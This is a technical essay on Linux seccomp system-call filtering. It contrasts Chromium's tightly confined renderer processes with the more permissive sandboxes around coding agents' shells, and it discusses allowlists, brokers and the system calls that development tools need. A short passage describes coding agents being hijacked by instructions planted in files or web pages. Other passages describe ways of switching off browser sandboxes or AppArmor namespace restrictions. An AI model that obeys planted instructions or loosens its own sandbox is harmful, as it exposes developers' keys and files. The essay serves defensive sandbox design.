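# System-call filtering for browser renderers and for coding agents' shells

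## System calls, filters and the two programs to be confined

System-call filtering limits what a running program can do by restricting the requests it can make to the operating-system kernel, the privileged software that controls a machine's disk, memory, network and processes. The main tool for this on Linux is seccomp, short for "secure computing". Web browsers use seccomp to contain the damage from a malicious page. More recently, coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code have started using it too. These agents are language models with software that lets them edit files and run shell commands on a developer's machine.

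Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is built on, lets the process that runs web pages make only a short list of system calls. A coding agent's shell typically runs under a filter that permits nearly every call, and separate rules limit the files and hosts the shell can reach. This difference might come from the work the two programs do or from choices that developers could make differently. To judge which, we need to know how filters work, starting with the system call itself.

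### One file read, from program to kernel

A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file or start a process. Ordinary programs cannot access the disk directly, because the processor runs them in a restricted mode. A test runner that needs the contents of `config.json` must therefore use system calls to read it.

To open a file, the program calls `open`, a C library function that is usually a thin wrapper around a system call. According to *syscalls(2)*, the Linux manual's overview of system calls, a typical wrapper copies its arguments into the right processor registers, makes the system call, and stores the error number if the call fails. On x86-64, the architecture of most desktop machines, the call's number goes into `eax` and up to six arguments go into `rdi`, `rsi`, `rdx`, `r10`, `r8` and `r9`, according to *syscall(2)*. A register cannot hold a file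 name, so the register for the path holds the memory address where the path begins. The wrapper then executes an instruction, also named `syscall`, and the processor switches to kernel mode.

According to Linux Foundation slides on this entry path, the kernel next checks a set of flags, one of which marks a thread with seccomp switched on, and then uses the call number as an index into a table of kernel functions. In a textbook example from James Madison University, number 0 is `read` and leads to the function `sys_read`.

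An `open` call goes to the virtual file system, the kernel layer that gives programs one interface to many kinds of filesystem. *Overview of the Linux Virtual File System* (Gooch, 1999) describes the sequence. The kernel looks up the path in a memory cache of directory entries, and if an entry is missing, it runs the lookup routine of the filesystem that holds the parent directory. It then allocates a structure for the open file, runs the filesystem's own open routine, and places the structure in the process's table of open files. The program gets back a file descriptor, which *open(2)* defines as a small non-negative integer that is an index into that table. To get the file's contents, the test runner then calls `read` with the descriptor, the address of an empty buffer and a length. The kernel doesn't need the path for this call, so the descriptor still refers to the same open file even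 if someone renames or deletes `config.json` in the meantime.

Two system calls can run code in several parts of the kernel, and many others lead to parts that few programs use. *SysXCHG* (Gaidis, Atlidakis and Kemerlis, 2023) counts 361 system calls in Linux 6.0.8, all open to every process by default. It also cites a survey of about 30,000 program files in Debian, in which the median file needed 90 calls and the 90th percentile needed 145. An attacker who takes over a program can also use the calls that the program doesn't need. A confined process's kernel attack surface is the kernel code that it can reach and in which it could trigger a flaw. A flaw there matters more than one in the program because the kernel controls the whole machine.

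### What a filter receives and what it can answer

The first version of seccomp, in Linux 2.6.12, allowed a process only `read`, `write`, `exit` and a call for returning from signal handlers. That mode still exists, and Kelly and Fuh, in *Sandboxing* (2025), used it to confine zlib, a widely used compression library. Compression needed only reads and writes, but loading a shared library, randomising memory addresses and allocating memory all make other calls that the programmer doesn't write explicitly. They therefore had to link the library statically and supply a small memory allocator.

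Linux 3.5 added the programmable kind. A seccomp filter is a small program attached to a Linux process that decides, from a system call's number and its raw arguments, whether the call proceeds. Developers write it in the instruction set of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which engineers first devised for sorting network packets. *seccomp(2)* specifies the filter's whole input, a read-only record that comes to 64 bytes:

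- the system call's number
- a code for the processor architecture and calling convention
- the address of the instruction that made the call
- the six argument registers

A filter sees a system call's arguments only as raw values. When the test runner opens `config.json`, the filter receives the address of the path but cannot read the text stored there. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* presents this as a protection, because if filters could follow addresses, another thread might swap the text after the check and before the kernel used it. A filter can check plain integers, such as the flags that request write access, but even these need care. Where a call takes a 32-bit integer, the kernel ignores the upper half of the 64-bit register but the filter sees all of it, so a careless comparison can miss a forbidden value with junk in the upper half.

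A filter has eight possible answers, listed here from the strictest to the most permissive.

| Answer | What happens |
|---|---|
| Kill the process | The call does not run, and the whole process ends. |
| Kill the thread | The call does not run, and only the calling thread ends, which can leave the rest of the process in a corrupt state. |
| Raise a signal | The call does not run. The kernel sends the signal SIGSYS, which the program's own code can handle. |
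| Return an error | The call does not run. The program receives an error number that the filter chose. |
| Notify a supervisor | The call waits while a separate process decides the result. |
| Notify a tracer | A debugger-like process can skip the call or change it. |
| Log | The call runs, and the kernel records it. |
| Allow | The call runs. |

A handler inside the program can catch the signal and send the request to a broker, a more privileged process that performs selected operations for a confined one. The kernel documentation recommends logging to developers who need to find out which calls their application makes.

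A process can have several filters. The kernel runs all of them on every call and applies the strictest result, so adding a filter can only tighten the policy. No process can remove a filter, and child processes inherit it. Before installing a filter, an unprivileged process must permanently give up the ability to gain privileges by starting programs such as `sudo`. Otherwise, a user could attach a filter that faked success when a privileged program tried to drop its privileges, and the program would keep running with them.

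### Allowlist and denylist

An allowlist refuses everything it does not name. Here is one in five lines of pseudocode:

```
if the architecture is not x86-64:    kill the process
if the call is read, write or close:  allow
if the call is openat:                allow
if the call is exit_group:            allow
otherwise:                            return "not permitted"
```

A denylist permits everything it does not name:

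```
if the architecture is not x86-64:    kill the process
if the number has the x32 bit set:    kill the process
if the call is ptrace:                return "not permitted"
if the call is mount:                 return "not permitted"
otherwise:                            allow
```

(`ptrace` lets one process control another, and `mount` attaches a filesystem.) Both filters check the architecture first, because the same number can refer to different calls under different calling conventions. Only the denylist needs the second line, which checks for x32, a variant convention that shares x86-64's architecture code and marks its calls with one extra bit in the number. An allowlist already refuses the marked numbers because they aren't on it. Without the check, a hostile program could set the bit and make calls that the denylist is meant to refuse.

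That example shows why the manual strongly recommends allowlists. The author of a denylist has to anticipate every form of every dangerous call, and Linux keeps adding calls. The change log of the kernel's *syscall_64.tbl*, the file that assigns numbers to x86-64 calls, shows five additions between February and November 2025, including new ways to read and set file attributes. A denylist last revised in January 2025 permits all five on a kernel that has them.

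Allowlists, by contrast, can block calls that a program needs. The sample above lists `openat` and `exit_group` because the C library makes those calls when a program uses `open` and `exit`. The GNU C library switched from `open` to `openat` in version 2.26, and an allowlist with only `open` would have broken programs whose own source had not changed. Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox* says that a developer needs an exhaustive list of the calls that the confined code could make, including code that somebody else wrote, and that producing one can be difficult without very good tests. If the list omits a call made only by rarely used code, the omission may go unnoticed until a user runs that code.

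### Two purposes of confinement

Confining a process can keep it away from files and hosts, such as the user's documents, saved passwords, or a server that would receive stolen data. It can also reduce the kernel code that the process can attack. Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* describes a layer for each purpose. The "semantics" layer blocks access to most resources, and the "attack surface reduction" layer shields the kernel.

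Linux namespaces limit what a process can reach but do little to protect the kernel from it. They give the process a private view of the system, for example an empty directory tree and a network with no connections, so it cannot name the user's files, let alone open them. But the process still makes its system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the machine. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, a post on the personal blog shayon.dev, points out that a bug in the handling of any of those calls bypasses the namespace.

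The five-line allowlist above cuts the kernel interface from hundreds of calls to five, but it doesn't restrict which files the process can read, because it permits `openat` for any path. Removing `openat` protects only files that the process hasn't already opened. Kelly and Fuh built a malicious library that opens a file in `/tmp` while the program is starting, before seccomp takes effect. Later, under seccomp's strictest mode, the library copies secrets into that file using only the permitted `write` call.

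Some filters serve both purposes. A filter that blocks every call for opening files or sockets keeps a process from obtaining new ones, and Chromium relies on seccomp for both layers in its graphics process. But the kernel documentation warns that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox" and tells developers to combine it with other mechanisms. The two purposes also depend on each other. The kernel enforces the rules about files, so an attacker who exploits the kernel can ignore them. A process that can write to certain entries under `/proc`, where Linux exposes running processes as files, may be able to tamper with another process that has a looser filter.

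Filesystem and network rules serve the first purpose. They name directories, files, hosts or ports instead of system calls. Coding agents enforce them mostly through three mechanisms. Landlock, part of the Linux kernel since version 5.13, lets an unprivileged process restrict its own access to files and, in later versions, to network ports. Bubblewrap is a Linux command-line tool that starts a program inside new namespaces containing only the parts of the system its caller selects. Seatbelt is the sandbox built into macOS, where the kernel checks a process's operations against a profile of rules.

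### A hostile page and a failing test

The renderer is the browser process that parses and runs the content of web pages. A page might contain an image that an attacker has crafted to trigger a memory error in the image decoder. If a user opens the page and the attack works, the attacker's machine code runs inside the renderer and can attempt any system call. Chromium's developers plan for this outcome and describe renderers as handling untrusted input and "likely to be compromised".

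So the browser's developers distrust both the page's author and the renderer from the start, even though they chose and built the renderer's code. They still trust the kernel and the main browser process. The main process acts as the broker, and a renderer that needs a resource has to send it a request. The attacker's next targets are the user's files, data from other sites, or a kernel flaw that would expose everything at once.

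A developer might type "fix the failing test" into a coding agent. The agent then runs the test suite, searches the source, edits a file in the workspace (the project directory it may write to), perhaps installs a missing package, and runs the tests again. The model writes the commands as it works, and a shell starts each of these programs.

It is harder to say what is untrusted in a coding agent's shell. The developer is trusted, and harm does not require a memory error or even an attack. The model can misread the situation and delete the wrong directory, or obey instructions that a stranger planted in a file or web page it reads. Willison (2026), a software developer's weblog, quotes a description of a worm, one half of which is "a payload that hijacks the agent". The shell also runs code as a normal part of the job, such as a package's install script, which does whatever its publisher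 wrote, or a test suite, which does whatever is in the project.

The developer's login keys, access tokens and source code in other directories are the first things at risk, and ordinary commands can reach them, so access to files and hosts is the more pressing concern. But an install script can carry machine code as hostile as any in a hijacked renderer, and a permissive filter lets that code attack far more of the kernel.

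Under either kind of confinement, a process can still corrupt its own output. In Kelly and Fuh's example, a hijacked compression library could receive "attack at dawn" and compress "surrender now" instead, so they want the parent program to treat everything it gets back as untrusted. A coding agent's output is source code in the workspace, which the developer may later run outside the sandbox.

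## What Chromium lets a renderer ask of the kernel

Chromium's developers write the renderer's filter as C++ functions, which a compiler turns into the BPF program that the kernel runs. Each function takes a system call's number and returns a seccomp action. On Linux, a renderer's filter has three layers of these functions. The top layer, Chromium's *bpf_renderer_policy_linux.cc* (2013), has the rules that apply only to renderers. A call with no rule there goes to a thin middle layer, Chromium's *bpf_base_policy_linux.cc* (2013), and then to the baseline policy that Chromium (2013) shares among several kinds of confined process. The files carry a 2013 copyright date, but developers have kept editing them.

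The outcome depends on the first layer that has a rule for the call. The renderer's own list allows `fsync`, which forces written data onto the disk, although the baseline alone would crash the process for making that call. The baseline refuses `set_robust_list`, which threading libraries use to clean up locks when a thread dies. Chrome makes this call so often that the refusals flooded the logs on some systems, so the developers allowed it in the middle layer. Neither of the upper two layers has a rule for `socket`, so the baseline's rule applies and the call returns the error EPERM, "operation not permitted".

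### Counting the calls

The baseline mostly handles calls in groups, such as `IsFileSystem` and `IsInotify`. Chromium's *syscall sets* (2013) defines these groups. The counts below cover every call that this file or the baseline names for x86-64. Each call is counted under the first rule that matches it when the three layers are checked from the top down, as they apply to desktop Linux. The upper two layers are from Chromium 139 (2025), the group definitions are from mid-2025, and the baseline is from a somewhat older copy.

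| Outcome | Calls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted outright | 74 | `read`, `write`, `munmap`, `epoll_wait` |
| Permitted with certain arguments | 28 | `mmap`, `clone`, `ioctl`, `futex` |
| Always refused with an error | 85 | `open`, `execve`, `socket`, `connect` |
| Always a crash | 138, plus every call that neither file names | `ptrace`, `mount`, `inotify_init` |

Renderers can also use `sendmsg`, `sendto`, `pipe` and `pipe2`. The table omits these four because the copies differ in age and don't fully show which arguments the filter checks. Including these four, a renderer can make 106 calls in at least some form. Chromium's change log shows that in late 2026 the developers also permitted one more `fcntl` command and one request of `arch_prctl`, which the table counts as a crash.

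The filter blocks more than two thirds of the 361 system calls in Linux 6.0.8. The 106 it allows are still more than the 90 that the median file in the Debian survey needed. The renderer's list is more unusual for what it omits, because it lacks the calls for opening files by name, which most ordinary programs need, and those for starting other programs or connecting to a network, which many need.

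### What a renderer does with 74 calls

Sorting the 74 unconditional calls by purpose shows why a renderer can manage with them.

| Purpose | Calls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Using descriptors that are already open | 18 | `read`, `pwrite64`, `recvmsg`, `fstat`, `close` |
| Asking who and where the process is | 12 | `getpid`, `getuid`, `getgroups` |
| Running, pausing and ending threads and processes | 12 | `sched_yield`, `nanosleep`, `exit_group` |
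| Waiting for something to happen | 11 | `poll`, `select`, `epoll_wait`, `eventfd2` |
| Managing memory | 9 | `brk`, `munmap`, `mremap`, `memfd_create` |
| Reading clocks, limits and system facts | 7 | `gettimeofday`, `setrlimit`, `uname` |
| Handling signals | 5 | `rt_sigaction`, `sigaltstack` |

Most of a renderer's work is computation, such as parsing HTML, laying out the page, running JavaScript and decoding images. Once the renderer has memory and threads, it can do this work without the kernel's help. It also needs clocks, and it exchanges messages with the rest of the browser through descriptors that are already open.

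Some entries exist for one feature. Renderers may call `setrlimit`, which changes a process's resource limits, because WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run at high speed, can need a larger address space than the renderer starts with. Each limit has a current value and a ceiling. According to a comment in the source, the risk is acceptable because a process cannot raise a ceiling once it has lowered it, and Chromium normally sets both values together.

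The filter decides whether to allow the 28 conditional calls by checking plain integer arguments, which it can read. Chromium's *syscall parameters restrictions* (2013) defines most of these checks. A renderer can map memory with `mmap`, but only with flags from an allowed set of eight, and it can use `kill` to send a signal only to itself. It can also use `mprotect` to make memory executable, because the JavaScript engine compiles scripts to machine code as they run. An attacker's machine code can therefore still run inside the renderer, but the filter limits which system calls it can make and with what arguments.

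Some kernel attack surface still remains. Threads use `futex` to wait for one another, so a multithreaded program needs it. According to a comment beside its entry, such calls are difficult to restrict, "but there is attack surface here". The filter permits only certain `futex` operations, and allows the more complicated ones that deal with thread priorities only if a build option enables them. An attacker can still try to exploit a flaw in a permitted operation.

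### Files, programs and networks

The baseline returns EPERM for calls that name a file by its path, including `open`, `openat`, `stat`, `rename` and `unlink`. It does the same for `execve`, which replaces the running program with another one. Chromium puts `execve` in the filesystem group, presumably because it takes a path, so a hijacked renderer that tries to start a shell with it gets an error and keeps running. `execveat`, a newer form of the same call, isn't in any group, so calling it crashes the process.

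`clone` creates both threads and processes, and its flags determine which. The filter checks them like this:

```
if the flags are exactly those the GNU C library uses for a thread:  allow
if the flags describe a fork or vfork:                               return "not permitted"
otherwise:                                                           crash
```

A new thread shares the renderer's memory and filter, so it gives an attacker nothing new. A new process would be harder to supervise, and a renderer has no legitimate reason to start one. (A newer call, `clone3`, passes its flags through a pointer that the filter cannot follow, so the filter reports it as missing and the C library goes back to `clone`.)

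The baseline refuses all six calls that create a socket or connect it to something (`socket`, `connect`, `bind`, `listen`, `accept` and `accept4`) and returns EPERM. It permits `socketpair`, which creates two connected sockets, but only for local sockets, which carry data between processes on one machine. Requesting any other kind crashes the renderer.

`ioctl` is a general-purpose call for sending requests to device drivers, each of which defines its own. The source describes it as potentially "very powerful". A desktop renderer can make only three of these requests. `TCGETS` reads a terminal's settings, and C libraries use it to check whether a descriptor is a terminal. `FIONREAD` returns the number of bytes waiting to be read. The third coordinates access to memory that the processor shares with graphics hardware. The renderer can't make any other `ioctl` request, even if it has an open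 descriptor for the device.

The baseline also blocks System V shared memory, an old family of Unix calls. Its memory segments are system-wide and outside the directory tree, so a process confined to an empty directory could still look for them by number. According to a comment in the source, these calls "give a lot of ambient authority and bypass the setuid sandbox", one of the mechanisms that hide files from the renderer.

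### What a refusal means

Chromium refuses system calls in different ways, depending on what it expects the calling code to do next. If ordinary code might try a call and carry on without it, the filter returns EPERM. One such call is `sendfile`, which copies data between two descriptors inside the kernel. According to the source, a program refused `sendfile` should be able to fall back to `read` and `write`, which do the same job with more copying.

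For a few newer calls, the filter returns ENOSYS, the error a kernel gives for a call it doesn't have. C libraries have to run on old kernels, so they often contain code for this case. One of these calls is `pidfd_open`, which gets a descriptor for a process. Renderers have no use for it, and the developers chose to "pretend pidfd_open doesn't exist".

The filter crashes the process if it makes any other system call, including one the developers have never considered. It therefore blocks `io_uring`, a large and fairly recent interface for queuing input and output, without a specific rule. The developers concede in a comment beside the default rule that some of these calls should return an error instead.

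A renderer crash is tolerable because the user can usually reload the lost page, and the main browser process and the other renderers keep running. Developers also learn about a call they didn't expect. It may be a harmless call missing from the list of allowed calls or the first sign of an attack, but in either case it has not run.

Seccomp protects the kernel by blocking disallowed calls. When it blocks one, it also raises SIGSYS, and a handler inside the renderer then deliberately crashes the program. Renderers can call `rt_sigaction`, which installs signal handlers, so an attacker who already controls one could replace Chromium's handler and avoid the crash, but the blocked call would still not run.

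### The other layer, and how Chromium arrived at two

Chromium confines a renderer in two layers. It applies the "semantics" layer first, then the system-call filter, which is the attack-surface layer. On older kernels, the semantics layer relies on a small helper program that starts with administrator rights. According to Chromium's documentation, this helper gives the renderer a view of the system with no network and no other processes, moves it into an empty read-only directory, removes its inherited privileges and returns it to the user's ordinary account. On modern kernels, Chromium can set up a similar confinement through user namespaces, without a privileged helper.

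The layers overlap because the filter also blocks `open` and `socket`, but each covers gaps in the other. According to the documentation, network access is difficult to restrict with a filter alone. The semantics layer also keeps a renderer from tampering with processes that have looser filters. Only the filter reduces the kernel code that a renderer can attack.

Chromium tried other combinations before this one. Its developers built an early sandbox on the original four-call seccomp mode and later removed it from the code base. They also used and then gave up SELinux and AppArmor, two systems of kernel-enforced access rules. In November, Chromium's post *A safer playground for your Linux and Chrome OS renderers* (2012) announced that 64-bit Chrome was using the programmable filters Linux had gained that year. It gave two examples of kernel features that renderers didn't need and the filter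 could deny: `vmsplice`, a specialised call for moving data into a pipe, and inotify, which watches files for changes. Using either one still crashes a renderer. The post also said that a broker kept the list of allowed calls small.

### A page that uploads a photo

Suppose a page lets the user choose a photo, shows a preview and then uploads it. The renderer runs the page, but it can't open the photo or connect to the server. The main browser process acts as its broker:

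1. The user clicks the upload button. The renderer sends the browser process a message asking it to let the user choose a file. Chromium calls its message system Mojo.
2. The browser process, which the renderer's filter doesn't cover, displays the file chooser. The user picks `holiday.jpg`, and the browser process now knows that the user has agreed to share that file.
3. If the renderer needs the contents, the browser process opens the file and passes the descriptor over a local socket. The kernel adds an entry for the open file to the renderer's own table, probably under a different number.
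4. The renderer uses `fstat` to get the file's size and `read` to get its contents, and then decodes the image for the preview. The filter permits both calls.
5. To send the photo, the renderer asks for a network request in another message, and a process with network access makes the connection.

No step lets the renderer open a second file. It could request `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, the user's private login key, but the browser process can refuse because the user never chose that file. A filter can't make this check because it can't read the path.

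jiang (2023) asked on Chromium's security mailing list, in *How does chromium renderer access filesystem on linux?*, why the filter returns an error for file calls instead of forwarding them to a broker automatically. Matt Denton, a Chromium developer, replied that a renderer's code has to request a file explicitly through Mojo. Chromium does forward calls automatically for utility processes, which often run third-party code. Some of that code, such as audio and graphics libraries, is already compiled, so Chromium's developers can't edit it to send messages. Each utility process therefore gets its own broker, and the sandbox turns calls to `open` into requests to that broker. Renderers don't need this because Chromium's developers write the code that requests files. Windows has no equivalent way to rewrite the calls, so the renderer code has to use messages there anyway.

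### The conditions that make the short list work

The design rests on three premises:

1. A renderer runs one program, which its developers know in advance.
2. The people who write the filter also build and test that program.
3. A broker does whatever else the program needs.

If all three hold, the developers can find out which calls the program makes, move the dangerous ones to the broker, and refuse the rest without breaking anything.

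The first premise holds even though a renderer runs scripts from any website and nobody can list those scripts beforehand. When a script draws or fetches something, Chromium's code makes the necessary system calls, not the script itself. A new website can therefore use the existing code in unexpected ways, but it doesn't introduce a new program that needs its own set of calls. The filter also helps keep the premise true by blocking both `fork` and `execve`.

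The broker meets the third premise, but someone has to write a message for every operation that a renderer needs from outside, and the process that receives the message has to check whether the request is reasonable. Chromium's developers can do this because they control both the renderer and the receiving process.

The second premise is only partly true. The C library sits between Chromium's code and the kernel, and Chromium's developers don't write it. On Linux it often comes from the user's distribution. Updates to the GNU C library (glibc) have several times changed which system calls an unchanged program makes, as when glibc switched from `open` to `openat`.

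A program calls `fstat` to get the size and other details of an open file. The system call of the same name takes a descriptor and no path, so the filter allows it. *Linux sandbox* (Denton, 2021) explains that glibc began to replace that system call with `fstatat`, passing the descriptor, an empty path and a flag called `AT_EMPTY_PATH`. This gives the same result, but `fstatat` can also look up any file by name, which Chromium has to prevent. The filter can check the flag but not whether the path is empty. The kernel ignores the flag when the path isn't empty, so checking the flag alone would let a renderer look up any path.

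Denton solved this by making every `fstatat` call raise SIGSYS. The signal handler runs inside the renderer, where it can read the path. If the path is empty and the flag is set, the handler calls the older `fstat` instead. Otherwise it returns an error. This is safe even if an attacker hijacks the renderer and bypasses the handler, because the handler has no more privileges than the rest of the renderer and the filter already allows direct calls to `fstat`.

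On some platforms, glibc uses the newer `statx` call for ordinary requests for file details. In another change made on the same day in July 2021, Denton wrote that there was no way to rewrite the call as something safe in a signal handler. The filter returns ENOSYS for requests that ask for the basic set of details, so glibc falls back to its older calls. It returns EPERM for other uses of `statx`.

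**`rseq`** registers a small area of memory that helps a thread perform certain operations without interruption. glibc does this registration itself, and according to a comment in the baseline, it can be disabled only immediately before a program starts. Chromium's developers permitted the call outright. A change in glibc therefore enlarged the kernel attack surface for every renderer, although Chromium's own code had not requested the feature.

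These cases weaken the second premise, but the design remains workable. Chromium's developers can't permanently settle which system calls the program makes, but they can respond to each change because they control the filter, its handlers and most of the code above the C library. People who build the browser differently have to do some of this work themselves. Kevin Kofler, who packaged a version of Chromium's engine for Fedora, called the `fstat` change "really not helpful behavior from glibc" and wrote a separate fix for that package. At that point, Fedora's main Chromium package did not yet have the fix.

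Alpine Linux uses musl instead of glibc as its C library, and has to alter Chromium's filter to run the browser. Its *musl sandbox.patch* adds `mremap` and `membarrier` to the memory calls that the baseline permits. An earlier version, *musl-sandbox.patch*, changed the check on `clone`, because Chromium's check accepts only the exact combination of thread flags that glibc uses. Chromium's allowlist is specific to both the program and the C library it is built with, so changing either can make the list wrong.

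### What a crash report tells the maintainers

The developers can't predict every change, so they need to find out quickly when the list is wrong. When a renderer makes an unexpected call, the handler described in Chromium's *sigsys handlers* (2013) records the call's number and first four arguments in the crash report and prints them to the error log. It then crashes the renderer by writing to a memory address built from the number and parts of the first two arguments.

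For example, suppose a faulty library tries to create a pair of internet sockets by calling `socketpair`, which is number 53 on x86-64, or `0x35` in hexadecimal. The first argument is 2, for internet sockets, and the second is 1, for a stream connection. The handler shifts the first argument left by 12 bits and the second by 20, then combines them with the call number to get the address `0x102035`. If the renderer crashes there, a maintainer can work out the call and both arguments from that address alone.

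The meaning of an `ioctl` number depends on which device receives it, so the handler for `ioctl` also records the type, size and owner of the file behind the descriptor. For calls that take a path, the report contains only the path's memory address, because their handler copies the arguments as raw numbers.

Earlier reports contained less information. Arabadji (2014), in *www-client/chromium-37.0.2062.120*, reported a crash on Gentoo Linux with the message "seccomp-bpf failure in syscall 0290". On x86-64, system call 290 is `eventfd2`, which threads use to wake each other. The baseline now permits it. The message identified the call but not the code that made it, and Gentoo closed the report for lack of further information.

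The changes have continued. In late 2026, Chromium permitted the `fcntl` command `F_DUPFD_QUERY`, which only checks whether two descriptors that the renderer already has open refer to the same open file. Davis (2025), in *Bug 1995035*, had added the command to Firefox's Linux sandboxes about a year earlier. Until Chromium permitted it, the filter crashed any renderer that used it.

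## What compilers, package managers, git and test runners need

Chromium's developers can keep a renderer's list of allowed system calls short because they know in advance which program it will run. A coding agent's shell has to run whatever programs a task requires. If a developer asks an agent to clone a Python web project, install its packages, compile the part written in C and run the tests, each step relies on system calls that a renderer's filter refuses.

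### From clone to test run

git, the version-control tool, first contacts the server that holds the repository. If the address uses SSH, an encrypted login protocol, git starts a separate program, `ssh`, to make the connection. `ssh` may then contact `ssh-agent`, a background program that holds the developer's login keys. git also creates files and directories whose names come from the repository, so the developer can't list them beforehand. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* catalogues ordinary work that fails when the sandbox around Claude Code is too strict, and one of its examples is the message "ssh-agent unreachable".

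Other git commands also start programs. `git log` and `git diff` send their output to a pager, a program of the user's choice that displays text a screen at a time. For this reason, Canella, Werner and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications*, could not remove from git's profile the system calls that start programs.

The package manager connects to a package index, works out which other packages the project depends on, and downloads them. It may also run code that the packages' publishers wrote. Python packages can include an installation script called `setup.py`, which can run any code. *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (2021) found that 51% of packages on PyPI, the main Python index, used one, and that about 99% of these scripts contained only a simple call to the standard set-up function. Only 642 packages (0.39%) imported other packages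 at installation, and the most common imports included modules for starting other programs and searching directories.

In *QUT-DV25*, Mehedi, Jurdak and colleagues (2025) installed 14,271 Python packages, about half of them malicious, on isolated machines. They recorded each package's system calls, network traffic and directory accesses during installation and for two minutes afterwards. A package whose code looks harmless can run a hidden installation script that sends data out. Installing a harmless package can also bring in a malicious version of a related one.

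A compiler opens the source files and any header files they include, then usually starts an assembler and a linker. A rule that hides a file from the agent can therefore break the build. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a system in which the compiler inherits the agent's restrictions, so it can't read the hidden file either.

Compilers can also have unexpected needs. A user of the programming language Mojo found that its compiler crashed inside the macOS sandbox of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to the forum thread *Mojo compiler crashes inside Codex sandbox on macOS*, the sandbox had refused a request for the processor's cache sizes, although the crash at first seemed to come from the compiler's crash reporter.

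The tests for a web project often start a server on a local port and connect to it. Some also need the Docker daemon, a background program that manages containers. Apache Magpie lists "address already in use" and "Cannot connect to Docker daemon" among the errors that a sandbox can cause but that look like unrelated bugs. If the tests use a browser, its processes need shared memory to exchange data. The Docker guide for Playwright, a browser-testing library, recommends giving Chromium access to the host machine's shared memory, because otherwise it can run out of memory and crash.

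When a test fails, the agent may run it under a debugger or under `strace`, which lists the system calls a program makes. Both rely on `ptrace`. *Playing in the Sandbox* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2025) describes a study in which one developer started a debugger to find out why a short program was calling `lseek`.

| Need | Main calls | Example | Documented by | In a renderer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | `clone`, `execve` | git starts a pager | Canella and colleagues | Error |
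| Opening paths found at run time | `openat` | An installation script searches directories | Mehedi and colleagues | Error |
| Connecting to hosts | `socket`, `connect` | A package contacts a server while installing | Mehedi and colleagues | Error |
| Listening on local ports | `bind`, `listen` | A browser-testing server waits on port 3000 | Playwright | Error |
| Shared memory | `openat`, `mmap` | Chromium's processes exchange data | Playwright | Partly permitted |
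| Tracing another process | `ptrace` | A debugger inspects a running program | Alhindi and Hallett | Crash |

### A test suite that starts a browser

If a project's tests open its pages in headless Chromium (the browser running without a window), Chromium tries to build its own sandbox inside the agent's. It moves some of its processes into new namespaces and attaches seccomp filters to them, so the shell's filter has to permit both operations.

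Permitting a program to install another filter adds little risk, because a new filter can only tighten the policy. Permitting it to create a user namespace is riskier, because the process gets administrator powers inside the namespace and can use them to reach kernel code that ordinary users normally can't.

General-purpose filters often refuse namespace calls for this reason. According to Docker's documentation, its default container filter denies `unshare`, which moves a process into new namespaces. In the forum post *Dockerizing Chrome Security Questions*, a developer who ran Chrome in a container as an ordinary user got the error "Failed to move to new namespace". Of the four workarounds the developer knew, two gave the container extra administrator powers, one removed the seccomp filter, and one used a filter written for Chrome.

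Playwright supplies a filter of this last kind, which is Docker's default profile plus permission to call `clone`, `setns` and `unshare` with any arguments. Playwright's guide recommends using this filter and a separate user account when visiting untrusted websites. For tests of trusted sites, the guide accepts running the browser as root, which is the Docker image's default and turns off Chromium's sandbox.

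Neither option suits a coding agent well. If the shell's filter permits the three namespace calls, install scripts can use them too. If the browser runs without its sandbox, a page that hijacks a renderer can make any call the shell's filter permits. Turning off the browser's sandbox is easier to justify when the tests load only the project's own pages, but those pages may include scripts from packages the agent has just installed.

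Changing the system-call filter may not be enough to let a program create user namespaces, because Ubuntu uses AppArmor to stop unprivileged programs from creating them. OpenAI's Codex documentation explains how to load an AppArmor profile that deals with this restriction. If the profile doesn't help, the documentation also gives a command that disables the restriction for the whole machine.

### How many calls one program needs

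Saying that development tools need nearly every system call, as these examples might suggest, conflates three claims: that the tools need many calls, that some of those calls are powerful, and that nobody can know the full set in advance. A large set limits how much kernel code a filter can close off. Powerful calls are dangerous even in a small set. If nobody can know the set in advance, any allowlist will eventually break something.

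For a single program, the set is usually modest. The survey of Debian programs cited earlier comes from DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues, in *sysfilter*. Their tool, also called sysfilter, works out a program's profile without running it:

1. It gathers the program file and the shared libraries that the file names.
2. It converts the machine code back into instructions and maps which functions call which. If the code stores a function's address, sysfilter counts that function as reachable, because the program might call it through the address later.
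3. It drops functions whose addresses appear only in code that can never run.
4. At each remaining `syscall` instruction, it works backwards to find the call number that the program puts in the register.

Sysfilter succeeded on 30,398 of the 33,829 program files tested from Debian's development version. Of the 347 system calls Linux then had, the median program needed 90 and the most demanding needed 215. All but one needed at least 40, even `/bin/false`, which only reports failure, because the code that loads shared libraries can reach that many. About 45% of the programs never used `execve`, and about 65% never used `listen`.

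The median program needs fewer system calls than a renderer can make, so the two designs can't differ simply because each development tool needs a huge number of calls.

DeMarinis and colleagues checked whether the profiles were complete enough to use by enforcing them on 411 program files and running the projects' own tests.

| Software | Program files | Calls permitted | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
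| FFmpeg | 124 | 167 | 3,756 |
| GNU Coreutils | 100 | 148 | 672 |
| GNU M4 | 1 | 70 | 236 |
| MariaDB | 156 | 153 | 2,059 |
| Nginx | 1 | 128 | 356 |
| Redis | 6 | 104 | 81 |
| SPEC CINT2006 | 12 | 82 | 12 |
| SQLite | 7 | 139 | 31,190 |
| Vim | 3 | 163 | 255 |
| GNU Wget | 1 | 107 | 130 |

For software with several program files, the table counts every call that any of them needs. All the tests passed, although about four fifths of them were SQLite's. DeMarinis and colleagues left out the tests that most resemble the work of an agent's shell, which are those that run arbitrary external programs, such as Vim scripts containing shell commands and Perl scripts for Nginx.

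They also took 23 known Linux kernel vulnerabilities and used the profiles to count how many of the 30,398 programs could still make the relevant system calls after filtering. They did not test the exploits themselves.

| Programs that keep the calls | Vulnerabilities | Examples of the calls |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 64% | 10 | `clone`, `socket`, `setsockopt`, `execve` |
| 9% to 46% | 5 | `waitid`, `mount`, `keyctl` |
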